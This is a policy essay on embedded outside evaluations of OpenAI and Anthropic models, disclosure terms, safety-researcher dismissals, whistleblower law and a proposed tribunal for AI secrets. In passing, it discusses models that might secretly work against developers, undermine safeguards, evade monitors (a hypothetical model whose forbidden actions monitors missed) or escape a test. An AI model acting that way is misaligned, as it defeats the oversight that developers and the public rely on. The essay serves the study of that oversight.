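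OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training.

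In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners. He thought the programme plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under the accord but clearly fell short of Altman's much stronger promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

### What evaluators may see and say

On 18 September, between the pledges and the pilots, the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on minimum conditions for embedding, with more than 100 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, who signed in a personal capacity. The letter is a useful standard for judging the contracts that followed:

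| Term | Minimum in the letter | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluators | Companies should embed several independent organisations with differing viewpoints | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four organisations, and must approve each Transluce employee |
| What they see and whom they talk to | Whatever senior risk staff see, with candid one-to-one conversations | Internal tools and systems, on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models and records. Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with staff who are not pre-approved |
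| Who pays | No payment may depend on the findings | Anthropic supplies equipment and a workspace | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing power, devices and workspace |
| What the company may remove | Only what would harm critical interests, such as security or privacy, through a time-limited process | Any non-public information, in the November study | OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, and bars results on internal-only models |
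| What evaluators may say about this | Their methods, their access and the broader terms | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How the restrictions affected their conclusions |
| Who sees the full findings | Evaluators can speak to the board promptly and without a filter | Anthropic, before publication | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, in Transluce's case |

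The Anthropic arrangement gives METR's staff more freedom than Jurkovic and colleagues had when they reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto the review. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that Anthropic has no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove the evidence, so it can prevent readers from finding out why METR considers a risk high.

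Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning traces. They also get selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents containing OpenAI's safety arguments. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access.

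In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how that affected its conclusions. This makes second-order transparency, which Thompson recommended to democracies, a contractual right. If Transluce asked for the log of a monitor's failures and OpenAI refused, readers would know to put less trust in any conclusion about that monitor. Transluce can also dispute a refusal, first with its contact at OpenAI and then with OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that is not enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

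A much worse term forbids Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. Suppose OpenAI had written the hypothetical 60-page report. Transluce could read about the three missed actions on page 55, but because the hacking model is unreleased, it could not publish that number or its own test results for the model. The committee would receive the full findings, while the public would get a report about released models. That report would look the same whether the hacking model had passed every test or failed them all, so it should not reassure readers about that model. If companies keep their most dangerous models for internal use, as some of their staff have proposed, this term will hide the most important findings from the public.

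Apollo's terms offer better protection against secrecy meant to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This should help when a number is merely embarrassing, but it helps less when the number is also confidential, as most test results are before publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the pilot.

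What Apollo learns in conversation is harder to publish. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if it verifies it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because the engineer may be mistaken. But to get confirmation, Apollo must tell OpenAI what it heard, and the list of approved contacts is short enough that OpenAI might guess who said it, so the engineer may prefer to say nothing.

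### The fight over publication

These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks. Weeks earlier, Amodei had rejected editorial control and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

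The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One person said the two sides had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said the evidence needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property.

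The fear of leaks is reasonable, because a person who has spent four months with OpenAI's training methods can't forget them. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures, which address this fear without censoring a report. Having company staff in the room would do more damage to outside scrutiny, because an evaluator who has noticed something odd may want to test it several times before the company finds out. Both companies may also be preparing to go public at very high valuations, as Reuters notes, which gives them a financial reason to control bad news.

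When OpenAI announced its programme, critics focused on how little the evaluators could see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Employees, she said, "help you find your blind spots." None of the organisations could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack.

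OpenAI replied that there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators could ask to talk to employees who were not yet approved. It was only partly right about standards. The AI Evaluator Forum had already published AEF-1, a standard for the operating conditions of outside evaluations, but the standard is voluntary and the industry has not agreed to it. METR and SecureBio were among its early adopters, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it works under at OpenAI.

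Von Arx makes a strong point about Slack. A formal document records what a team decided, but messages may also show that someone doubted the decision and lost the argument. Slack also holds private and commercial material unrelated to safety, so full access would be a large concession for a company. OpenAI could give evaluators most of the benefit by letting them search only the channels of the teams that train and monitor the model being evaluated.

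### Four organisations and one opinion

The argument from the number of judges depends on how many competent people consider the same question. The four organisations at OpenAI mostly consider different questions. This was deliberate. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected several assessors to take different parts of the work according to their expertise. Apollo, METR and Transluce all study model misbehaviour, but they look at different evidence.

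Dividing the work covers more ground but leaves fewer people checking each part. Suppose a team has a 40 per cent chance of finding a given flaw in a part it examines. If all four teams examined every part equally well, the chance that at least one would find the flaw would be 87 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if each team kept to its own part. The real difference is probably smaller, because a team with less to cover can spend more time on it.

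The six METR employees at Anthropic consider the same evidence, but they share an employer and a method. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.5), or 1.7, independent people. A second team of six with the same internal correlation would raise this to 2.3 if its errors had a correlation of 0.3 with METR's, or to 2.9 if that correlation were 0.1. These correlations are guesses, but they suggest that Anthropic would gain more by letting a quite different organisation repeat part of METR's work than by admitting six more people from METR.

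METR also works at both companies, so it can notice when something normal at one would be strange at the other. The ban Reuters described would have prevented this if it had applied to whole organisations. But if METR's methods miss a certain kind of deception, they may miss it at both companies. The letter's signatories wanted several organisations to examine each company and to publish how their conclusions differed. OpenAI has had several organisations examine it, but publishing how their conclusions differ will be difficult if each has studied a different question, because there will be no conclusions on the same question to compare.

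The way companies choose evaluators may also make the evaluators more alike. OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns. It had also worked with Apollo several times before. Apollo sometimes criticized OpenAI's models in that work, so their history isn't a sign of bias, but OpenAI did know Apollo's methods when it chose Apollo. An unfamiliar critic would have been more likely to find something OpenAI did not expect.

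### What readers learned from METR's reports

METR published the first report from inside Anthropic on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's access. The report examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but found some hard to describe clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to withhold.

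Readers could scrutinise an earlier METR study much more fully. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside their companies would act without authorisation. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

METR had more access in the autumn but could publish less of the evidence it relied on. Two reports are too few to establish a pattern, and their subjects differ. How fast AI is improving a company's research is among its most commercially sensitive information, while a failure by its monitors is mostly embarrassing. Still, a conflict between access and publication is to be expected, because the deeper an evaluator's access, the more its conclusions will rest on information the company has some reason to keep from competitors.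 Deeper access may therefore make an evaluator's conclusions more likely to be right but harder for anyone else to check.

METR has publicly disagreed with a company that gave it private access. In May, METR (2026) used unpublished material from Anthropic to review the company's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR said publicly that it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. It also published the original and an updated version of its review, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its assessment had changed. Someone who read only Anthropic's report could have suspected that the argument was weak, but could not have known whether the unpublished material fixed it.

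These reports allow only some of the scrutiny that the argument for open criticism calls for. Outsiders can criticise METR's conclusions, its methods and the terms it accepted. They can't reinterpret evidence that Anthropic removed, so the November report falls well short of what Cotra calls evidence transparency. They also can't repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. A developer could partly meet this need for repeatable tests by giving a second vetted organisation the same transcripts and asking it to redo a random tenth of the first one's analysis. The two organisations could then publish how often they agreed without revealing secrets.

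### Who can hold the developer to its word?

METR's November report was informative enough to have political effects. NPR reports that the report raised concern about how close leading companies were to AI that could build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people responded by calling for new regulation. Citizens and legislators could act on METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence. This gain for accountability depended on METR's right to publish conclusions that Anthropic could not edit.

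A December dispute between OpenAI and Apollo was less encouraging. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". In November, OpenAI had promised access to selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision during the talks.

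Outsiders cannot tell which of them has described the negotiations correctly, and OpenAI may yet widen the access. But what Apollo can conclude depends heavily on the scope of that access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer. One claim in Apollo's pilot is that models have not attempted to undermine their safeguards during internal use. A single attempt would disprove this, but confirming it requires searching nearly all of the models' internal use.

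Suppose the models made five such attempts, scattered at random over ten equal sets of records. An evaluator who received one set would have a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^5) of receiving at least one of the attempts, and would then have to recognise it. Finding nothing would make the claim only slightly more credible. Nightingale judged that the access on offer was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's pilot. If Meinke described the scope correctly, then by this reasoning Nightingale was probably right about the claim concerning internal use.

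The dispute also shows why evaluators should be free to discuss the limits placed on their work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. The public therefore learned of the problem within three weeks, while OpenAI could still correct it, instead of waiting for a report in the spring. If Apollo had been free to discuss only its findings, a report that found no problems could have misled many readers.

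But publicity is Apollo's main recourse. A developer that dislikes criticism can choose another evaluator next time, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to complain less. The letter's signatories asked for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, which reduces this pressure, but it hopes for broader and deeper access in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it.

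Under these arrangements, the hospital manager with the flawed software can now read what METR concluded and how far its findings depend on secrets. But she has no right to start a complaint or get an answer, and she had no say in the rules. Transluce's published terms include no power to make OpenAI pause a model. The board committee, which Transluce describes as independent, will see Transluce's full findings, but it answers to the OpenAI Foundation and not to her. If the committee did nothing about a serious finding on an internal model, Transluce could not tell her what the finding was.

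Embedded evaluation leaves power over the models almost as concentrated as before. Transluce's staff will work in OpenAI's building on OpenAI's devices. They can bring some of their own tools, but they can't take a model with them when they leave. They also can't use what they learn to defend a hospital against the hacking model or to build a rival to it.

Embedded evaluation could even concentrate power if governments accepted it as a substitute for their own oversight. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, saying that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the strongest models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. The letter's signatories and Transluce both insist that embedded evaluators should add to other forms of oversight, not replace them. A government that followed OpenAI's advice would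 let the developer choose its overseers, decide what they see and, for unreleased models, decide whether anyone else hears what they found.

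## Who should decide what stays secret, and for how long?

A developer that decides what its overseers may publish also decides how long its secrets last. The best argument for letting it lean towards secrecy is that it can publish withheld information later but can't make published information secret again, so it should wait when it is unsure.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that publishing a document would do good, worth 6 on some scale, and a 30 per cent chance that it would do harm, worth −10. Publishing today has an expected value of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10, or 1.2. That is better than keeping the document secret for ever, which is worth 0. But suppose six months of work would settle whether the document is harmful, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 6 to 5. The overseer could then publish the document if it was harmless and withhold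 it if it was harmful, so waiting would have an expected value of 0.7 × 5, or 3.5.

This result assumes that somebody will later review the decision. If nobody does, the document stays secret and waiting is worth nothing. If the probability of a proper review is *q*, waiting is worth 3.5*q*, so publishing today is better whenever *q* is below about 34 per cent. The argument from reversibility therefore supports secrecy with a review date much more strongly than secrecy without one.

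A review may also fail because the evidence for releasing a secret is part of the secret. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the accident report. The air force refused, citing military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The secrecy could in principle have been reversed, but for half a century nobody with the power to reverse it had both the report and a reason to open it. In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found a declassified copy online. It gave no technical details of the secret equipment, but it recorded that the plane lacked heat shields meant to prevent engine fires. The families went back to court and lost, because the judges found no proof that the air force had lied.

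People who keep a secret often also gain from delaying its release. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all government records on the assassination of President Kennedy by October 2017, but it let the president extend the deadline for particular records by certifying that they still had to be withheld. Presidents of both parties then postponed the release of thousands of documents at the request of the agencies that held them, and a large batch was not released in full until March 2025.

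The most serious reply is that people may make irreversible decisions because of a secret, even if the secret itself can later be published. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical hacking model withholds page 55, which records the monitors' three failures, and meanwhile uses the model to build a successor. If the developer published the page a year later, people would learn what went wrong, but it might be too late to do anything about it.

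These replies weaken the common claim that distributed oversight keeps decisions revisable because somebody can always notice a mistake and object. A decision based on secret evidence is revisable only if the evidence still exists and someone other than its keeper will re-examine it by a known date, before the consequences become permanent. Reversibility is a good reason both to delay publishing dangerous details and to stop a developer from taking irreversible steps based on evidence that nobody else has examined.

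### The board that changed its mind

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it hardly ever spread from person to person. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish.

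The board unanimously advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. The government announced this advice in December 2011. The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back while they waited to see whether officials could set up a way to send the full versions to scientists who needed them.

At the end of March 2012 the board considered revised versions and reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately help anyone misuse the virus. It also thought that knowing the mutations might help health workers spot dangerous strains in birds, and that countries would share virus samples more readily if scientists shared results. Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus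 through the air did not die of it, which many people had not understood. There was still no practical way to give the details only to selected scientists, partly because of export controls and freedom of information law. Both papers appeared within three months.

The case supports waiting. The board could correct its first decision because it had chosen the reversible option, and because the authors could respond and the journals wanted a decision. The delay lasted about half a year. If only the developer of an AI model knew about an unjustified secret, no authors or journals would be pressing for its release.

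The reversal is less reassuring about the board's independence. Michael Osterholm, one of its members, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce that result, and that the board had heard too much from people with an interest in publication. The vote alone doesn't show whether he was right. But because the 12 to 6 split was public, outsiders could see that a third of the people who had read Fouchier's paper were still worried, which an announcement of the decision alone would have hidden.

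Without a system for selective sharing, an AI oversight board can only publish everything or publish a summary, and it will sometimes publish too much because a summary would be useless to defenders. Before an urgent software flaw is found, the developer and its overseers should therefore decide how to send the details to the people who can repair it.

### A court that heard one side

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to decide, in secret, whether the government could spy on particular people inside the United States. For most of its history only the government's lawyers appeared before it. From 1979 to 2012 the court approved almost 34,000 applications and rejected about a dozen.

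That figure makes the court look more compliant than it was, because judges often had the government change applications before approving them. In 2013 the court's presiding judge told the Senate that 24.4 per cent of applications over three months had changed substantially after the court's questions. The government may also have avoided sending applications that it expected the court to reject.

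The court did worst on a question of law. From 2006 its judges repeatedly approved a programme under which the NSA collected records of most Americans' telephone calls, and more than a dozen of them signed the orders. The public learned of the programme in 2013 only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one of the orders. In 2015 the first ordinary appeals court to rule on the programme heard both sides and held that Congress had never authorised it. The judges who approved it had each heard only the government's argument, so their agreement was much weaker evidence that the programme was lawful than a dozen independent opinions would have been.

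Later in 2015 Congress told the court to appoint outside advisers with security clearance when a case raised a new or significant question of law, unless the judge thought this inappropriate. The advisers have made some difference. In 2018 they argued that the FBI was breaking the law by not recording which of its searches of intercepted messages were about Americans. The court agreed, an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules.

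The advisers have had much less effect on routine cases, in which they seldom take part. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications, rejected 26 completely and 50 in part, and changed 391. The changed applications were 24 per cent of the total, about the same share as in 2013, before there were any advisers. The newer rejection figures include applications that the government withdrew after learning that a judge would refuse them, so they are not directly comparable with the older, lower figures.

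A legal adviser might not catch a false statement of fact either. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to spy on Carter Page, who had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four without an adviser taking part. Whoever judges an AI developer's request for secrecy should have somebody check the facts, since the developer will have written the only account of them. A request to withhold page 55 might describe the three failures as a minor technical matter, and a judge who never saw the log would have no reason to doubt it.

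### Advocates who cannot speak to their clients

Britain goes further and always gives the excluded person a representative, called a special advocate, in certain kinds of closed hearing. Parliament created the role in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled that people facing deportation on security grounds needed a better way to challenge secret evidence. The advocate is a barrister with security clearance who reads the evidence, argues that the government should disclose more of it, and challenges the rest on the person's behalf.

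The advocate may talk freely to the person before reading the secret material. After reading it, the advocate needs the court's permission to ask the person anything about it, and the government learns of the request. Suppose a secret report puts a man at a meeting in Leeds on 4 March. He may have a hospital record that shows he was elsewhere, but the advocate can't ask where he was that day without revealing what the report says, and he doesn't know which date to account for.

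Special advocates have been some of the system's strongest critics. Ian Macdonald, one of the most senior, resigned in 2004 because he thought his role gave false legitimacy to detention without trial. In 2011, when the government proposed to use closed hearings in ordinary civil cases, 57 special advocates signed a response that called the procedure inherently unfair. They said they could not take instructions on the evidence and had no practical way to call their own expert witnesses. They had sometimes won cases, but they said this did not make the hearings fair. Parliament extended the procedure anyway in 2013. The advocates' criticism deserves a lot of weight because they were among the few people who had seen the system from inside, and they were arguing against work that paid them.

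The courts have provided a partial remedy. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet. It held that the government had to tell people under these orders enough about the allegations for them to instruct their advocates effectively. Lawyers call this minimum the gist. The requirement applies even if the government says that revealing the gist would harm security, so the government may have to drop an allegation to keep the gist secret.

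An advocate for the public could do similar work in disputes about AI secrets. The hospital manager whose software contains one of the 40 flaws knows how quickly her staff can install a repair and what would happen if the system failed, which a vetted overseer is unlikely to know. If the developer wants to keep the flaw secret for another six months, the advocate should be able to tell her the gist, perhaps that an unreleased model can break into a kind of software that hospitals use. The advocate should also be able to ask how a delay would affect the hospital, which she could answer without seeing the attack code.

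In AI oversight, an advocate for the public can ask questions more safely than a special advocate can, because putting them to hundreds of hospitals at once reveals much less about which one has the flaw. Special advocates represent particular people who may be dangerous, so almost any question they ask could warn a suspect.

### What the new laws let developers remove

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets AI developers redact the documents it requires them to publish. The law firm ZwillGen lists four main grounds for redaction: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those grounds allow, and keep the full version for five years.

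New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The original version, still useful for comparison, gave officials a stronger right to see what developers removed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

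| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Safety protocol, with redactions | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to deal with serious risks |
| Permitted grounds for removal | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, legal duties | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
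| Who sees the original | Nobody outside the company automatically | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, apart from anything federal law protects | The EU's AI Office |
| Date for publishing what was removed | None | None | None |

The European arrangement is the best of these for checking redactions, because an official can compare the public summary with the full report. In California, an official would first need a reason to ask for the original. All of these arrangements allow removals for commercial reasons, and a developer could use that allowance to hide an embarrassing test. California makes this a little harder by requiring an explanation for each redaction, but the developer writes the explanation.

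California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). They must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and must state whether it involved internal use of a model. The office or the attorney general may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The public can't obtain the reports under California's open records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary.

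These laws let governments learn about a danger sooner, but give no one outside government a way to challenge a redaction. They also set no expiry dates for secrecy, even though much of what they protect will lose its value quickly. Charnock and colleagues suggest a simple improvement for information about which models belong to the same family. Developers would share it with auditors and regulators first and with the public after a short delay, as some already do when they release a model.

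### The three dismissals at OpenAI

If every official channel fails, the public may learn of an abuse only because an insider breaks the rules, as Sagar concluded about governments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats clear whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to learn more than developers choose to disclose. But an insider who decides alone what to reveal may be wrong about the danger, and a developer can describe a justified warning as a leak.

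OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the end of September 2026 is hard to judge for this reason. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), a spokesperson said the company's investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Press reports said they had shared confidential information with an outside safety group, which OpenAI did not name.

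The researchers deny it. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email.

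On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time. According to the letter, Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, they wrote, had asked IT to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes. They also denied being the source of a news story about a kind of model that is harder to monitor, and said the story had damaged their work.

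OpenAI's account is less detailed. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the memo, the leader agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping the promise to admit outside evaluators and setting clear rules for how staff may work with them. METR declined to comment.

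A later report, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), says that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, another safety organisation, at the time and had investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR's staff. Each side could use this detail, because people turn on disappearing messages both to hide a breach of the rules and to keep sensitive conversations from being stolen.

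Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company has not published what it thinks the three revealed. It may have good reasons. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Those details could help a thief, but they could also be what an investigator needs to understand how a model escaped from a test. An independent person with access to the messages could probably settle much of this in a few days, but OpenAI investigated the case, decided it and carried out the punishment itself.

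Even if the dismissals were fair, they may discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. Korbak and colleagues say people they used to work with are afraid to do things that were normal a month earlier. Such fear would make embedded evaluation less useful, because evaluators depend on staff to tell them what the documents leave out. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared and why this justified dismissal. They also asked the company to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. That promise would go too far if it covered any information and any recipient, because it would then protect an employee who gave anyone the attack code on pages 21 to 35 and described this as a warning.

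### Whom a whistleblower may tell

The law would probably not have protected the researchers if they had shared secrets with METR. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted by Nolan, says California generally protects employees who report to the government, law enforcement or their own company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. Bullock thinks it is probably right not to protect employees who go to private safety groups.

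There is a reasonable case for protecting only disclosures to officials. Officials have a legal duty to keep secrets, but private researchers may have none, so a general right to tell outside groups would let each employee choose a recipient who has no such duty. But the rule works badly when an evaluator is already inside the company and has signed a confidentiality agreement, because telling that evaluator about a missing log adds little risk of a leak. A law could protect disclosures to evaluators on an official list, as long as the information concerns the risk they are there to assess.

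Ordinary whistleblower laws also tend to protect only reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in a 2024 open letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had risked almost $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which later backed down.

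SB 53 protects some warnings about catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility to this group. An engineer who maintains the servers might be the first to notice that somebody had switched off a monitoring system, but would not have this protection.

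Internal reports can fail too. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests, according to the letter from the House Democrats. The executives reportedly answered that slower testing would delay the models' release.

A sensible law would therefore protect employees who report a problem in stages. Suppose an engineer finds that the monitors missed nine forbidden actions, but page 55 lists three. She would first tell the developer's safety staff or an embedded evaluator. If they didn't correct the page within, say, two weeks, or if she had good reason to expect retaliation, she could take the log to a public body with the power to stop the model's use. If that body also did nothing while the danger continued, the law would protect her for telling the public that the true number was nine,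 but not for publishing how the model got past the monitors, because people can understand the warning without that detail.

### A judge who does not gain from the secret

The hardest part of such a system is choosing the public body. A developer gains from hiding its failures and methods. An intelligence agency might want to keep the 40 flaws secret so it could use them. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to accept the developer's redactions. None of them should make the final decision, though all may have useful evidence.

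A small tribunal would be better, with members who serve a single fixed term and may not work for a developer for some years afterwards. A levy on all large developers could pay for it, so that no company could punish an unwelcome ruling by withdrawing its money. The tribunal would need technical staff who could inspect the developer's records, to avoid the surveillance court's mistake of relying on one side's account of the facts. It would also need a permanent advocate for disclosure, who would have the right to tell outsiders the gist of a dispute.

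Some evidence suggests that officials judge other people's secrets more critically than their own. Since the 1990s, an American panel drawn from several departments has heard appeals from people who were refused classified documents. In its first two decades, it released most of the documents it considered, at least in part. The agencies had already reviewed those documents and decided to withhold them, but officials from other agencies disagreed. This doesn't mean that most secrets are unjustified, because people probably appealed the weakest refusals.

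The longer a developer wants to keep something secret, the more it should have to prove. An American presidential order of 2009 told officials not to classify information if there was significant doubt about the need. But under the argument from reversibility, doubt is a reason to wait. The tribunal's rules could reconcile these principles by letting a developer withhold something for 30 days if it gives a plausible account of the harm, while the tribunal examines the evidence. To keep the secret longer, the developer would have to show who could use the information, what they could do with it that they can't do already, and why a shorter redaction would not be enough. The same order forbade officials to classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, and the tribunal's rules should forbid developers to keep secrets for those reasons too.

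Each secret should also expire on a set date unless the tribunal renews it, and that date should depend on the reason for secrecy. Six months is a sensible first term for hacking methods, since open-weight models will catch up in about that time. Instructions for making a pathogen may remain dangerous for decades, so they need regular review instead of a promise of publication. If a different person carries out each review and has an even chance of catching an unjustified secret, only one in eight such secrets would survive three reviews.

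The Kennedy records are a warning against letting whoever keeps a secret renew it. But automatic publication could be disastrous if the tribunal misses a deadline because it is busy. For model weights, pathogens and working attacks, a missed deadline should instead lead to an immediate hearing and a public notice that the review is late. Everything else should be published if the deadline is missed.

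Anyone affected should be able to appeal, including people who don't know exactly what the secret is. The hospital manager could ask the tribunal whether a developer is withholding information about a flaw in her software, and the tribunal could consider whether she needs to know. Its answer must not help attackers who ask the same question, so it might reply only to verified hospitals. While the tribunal considered her appeal, the developer would not be allowed to take any irreversible step that relied on the disputed evidence, such as using the model to train a successor.

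A tribunal in one country could not decide for the rest of the world. If officials in Brussels and California both hold a developer's secrets, either can end the secrecy everywhere by publishing, which is the unilateralist's curse again. Giving each a veto would let the more cautious government, or one that wanted to use the attack, keep the secret forever. They could instead agree to notify each other before publishing, allow a short period for objections, and answer each objection in writing. The tribunal that received the appeal would still make the final decision.
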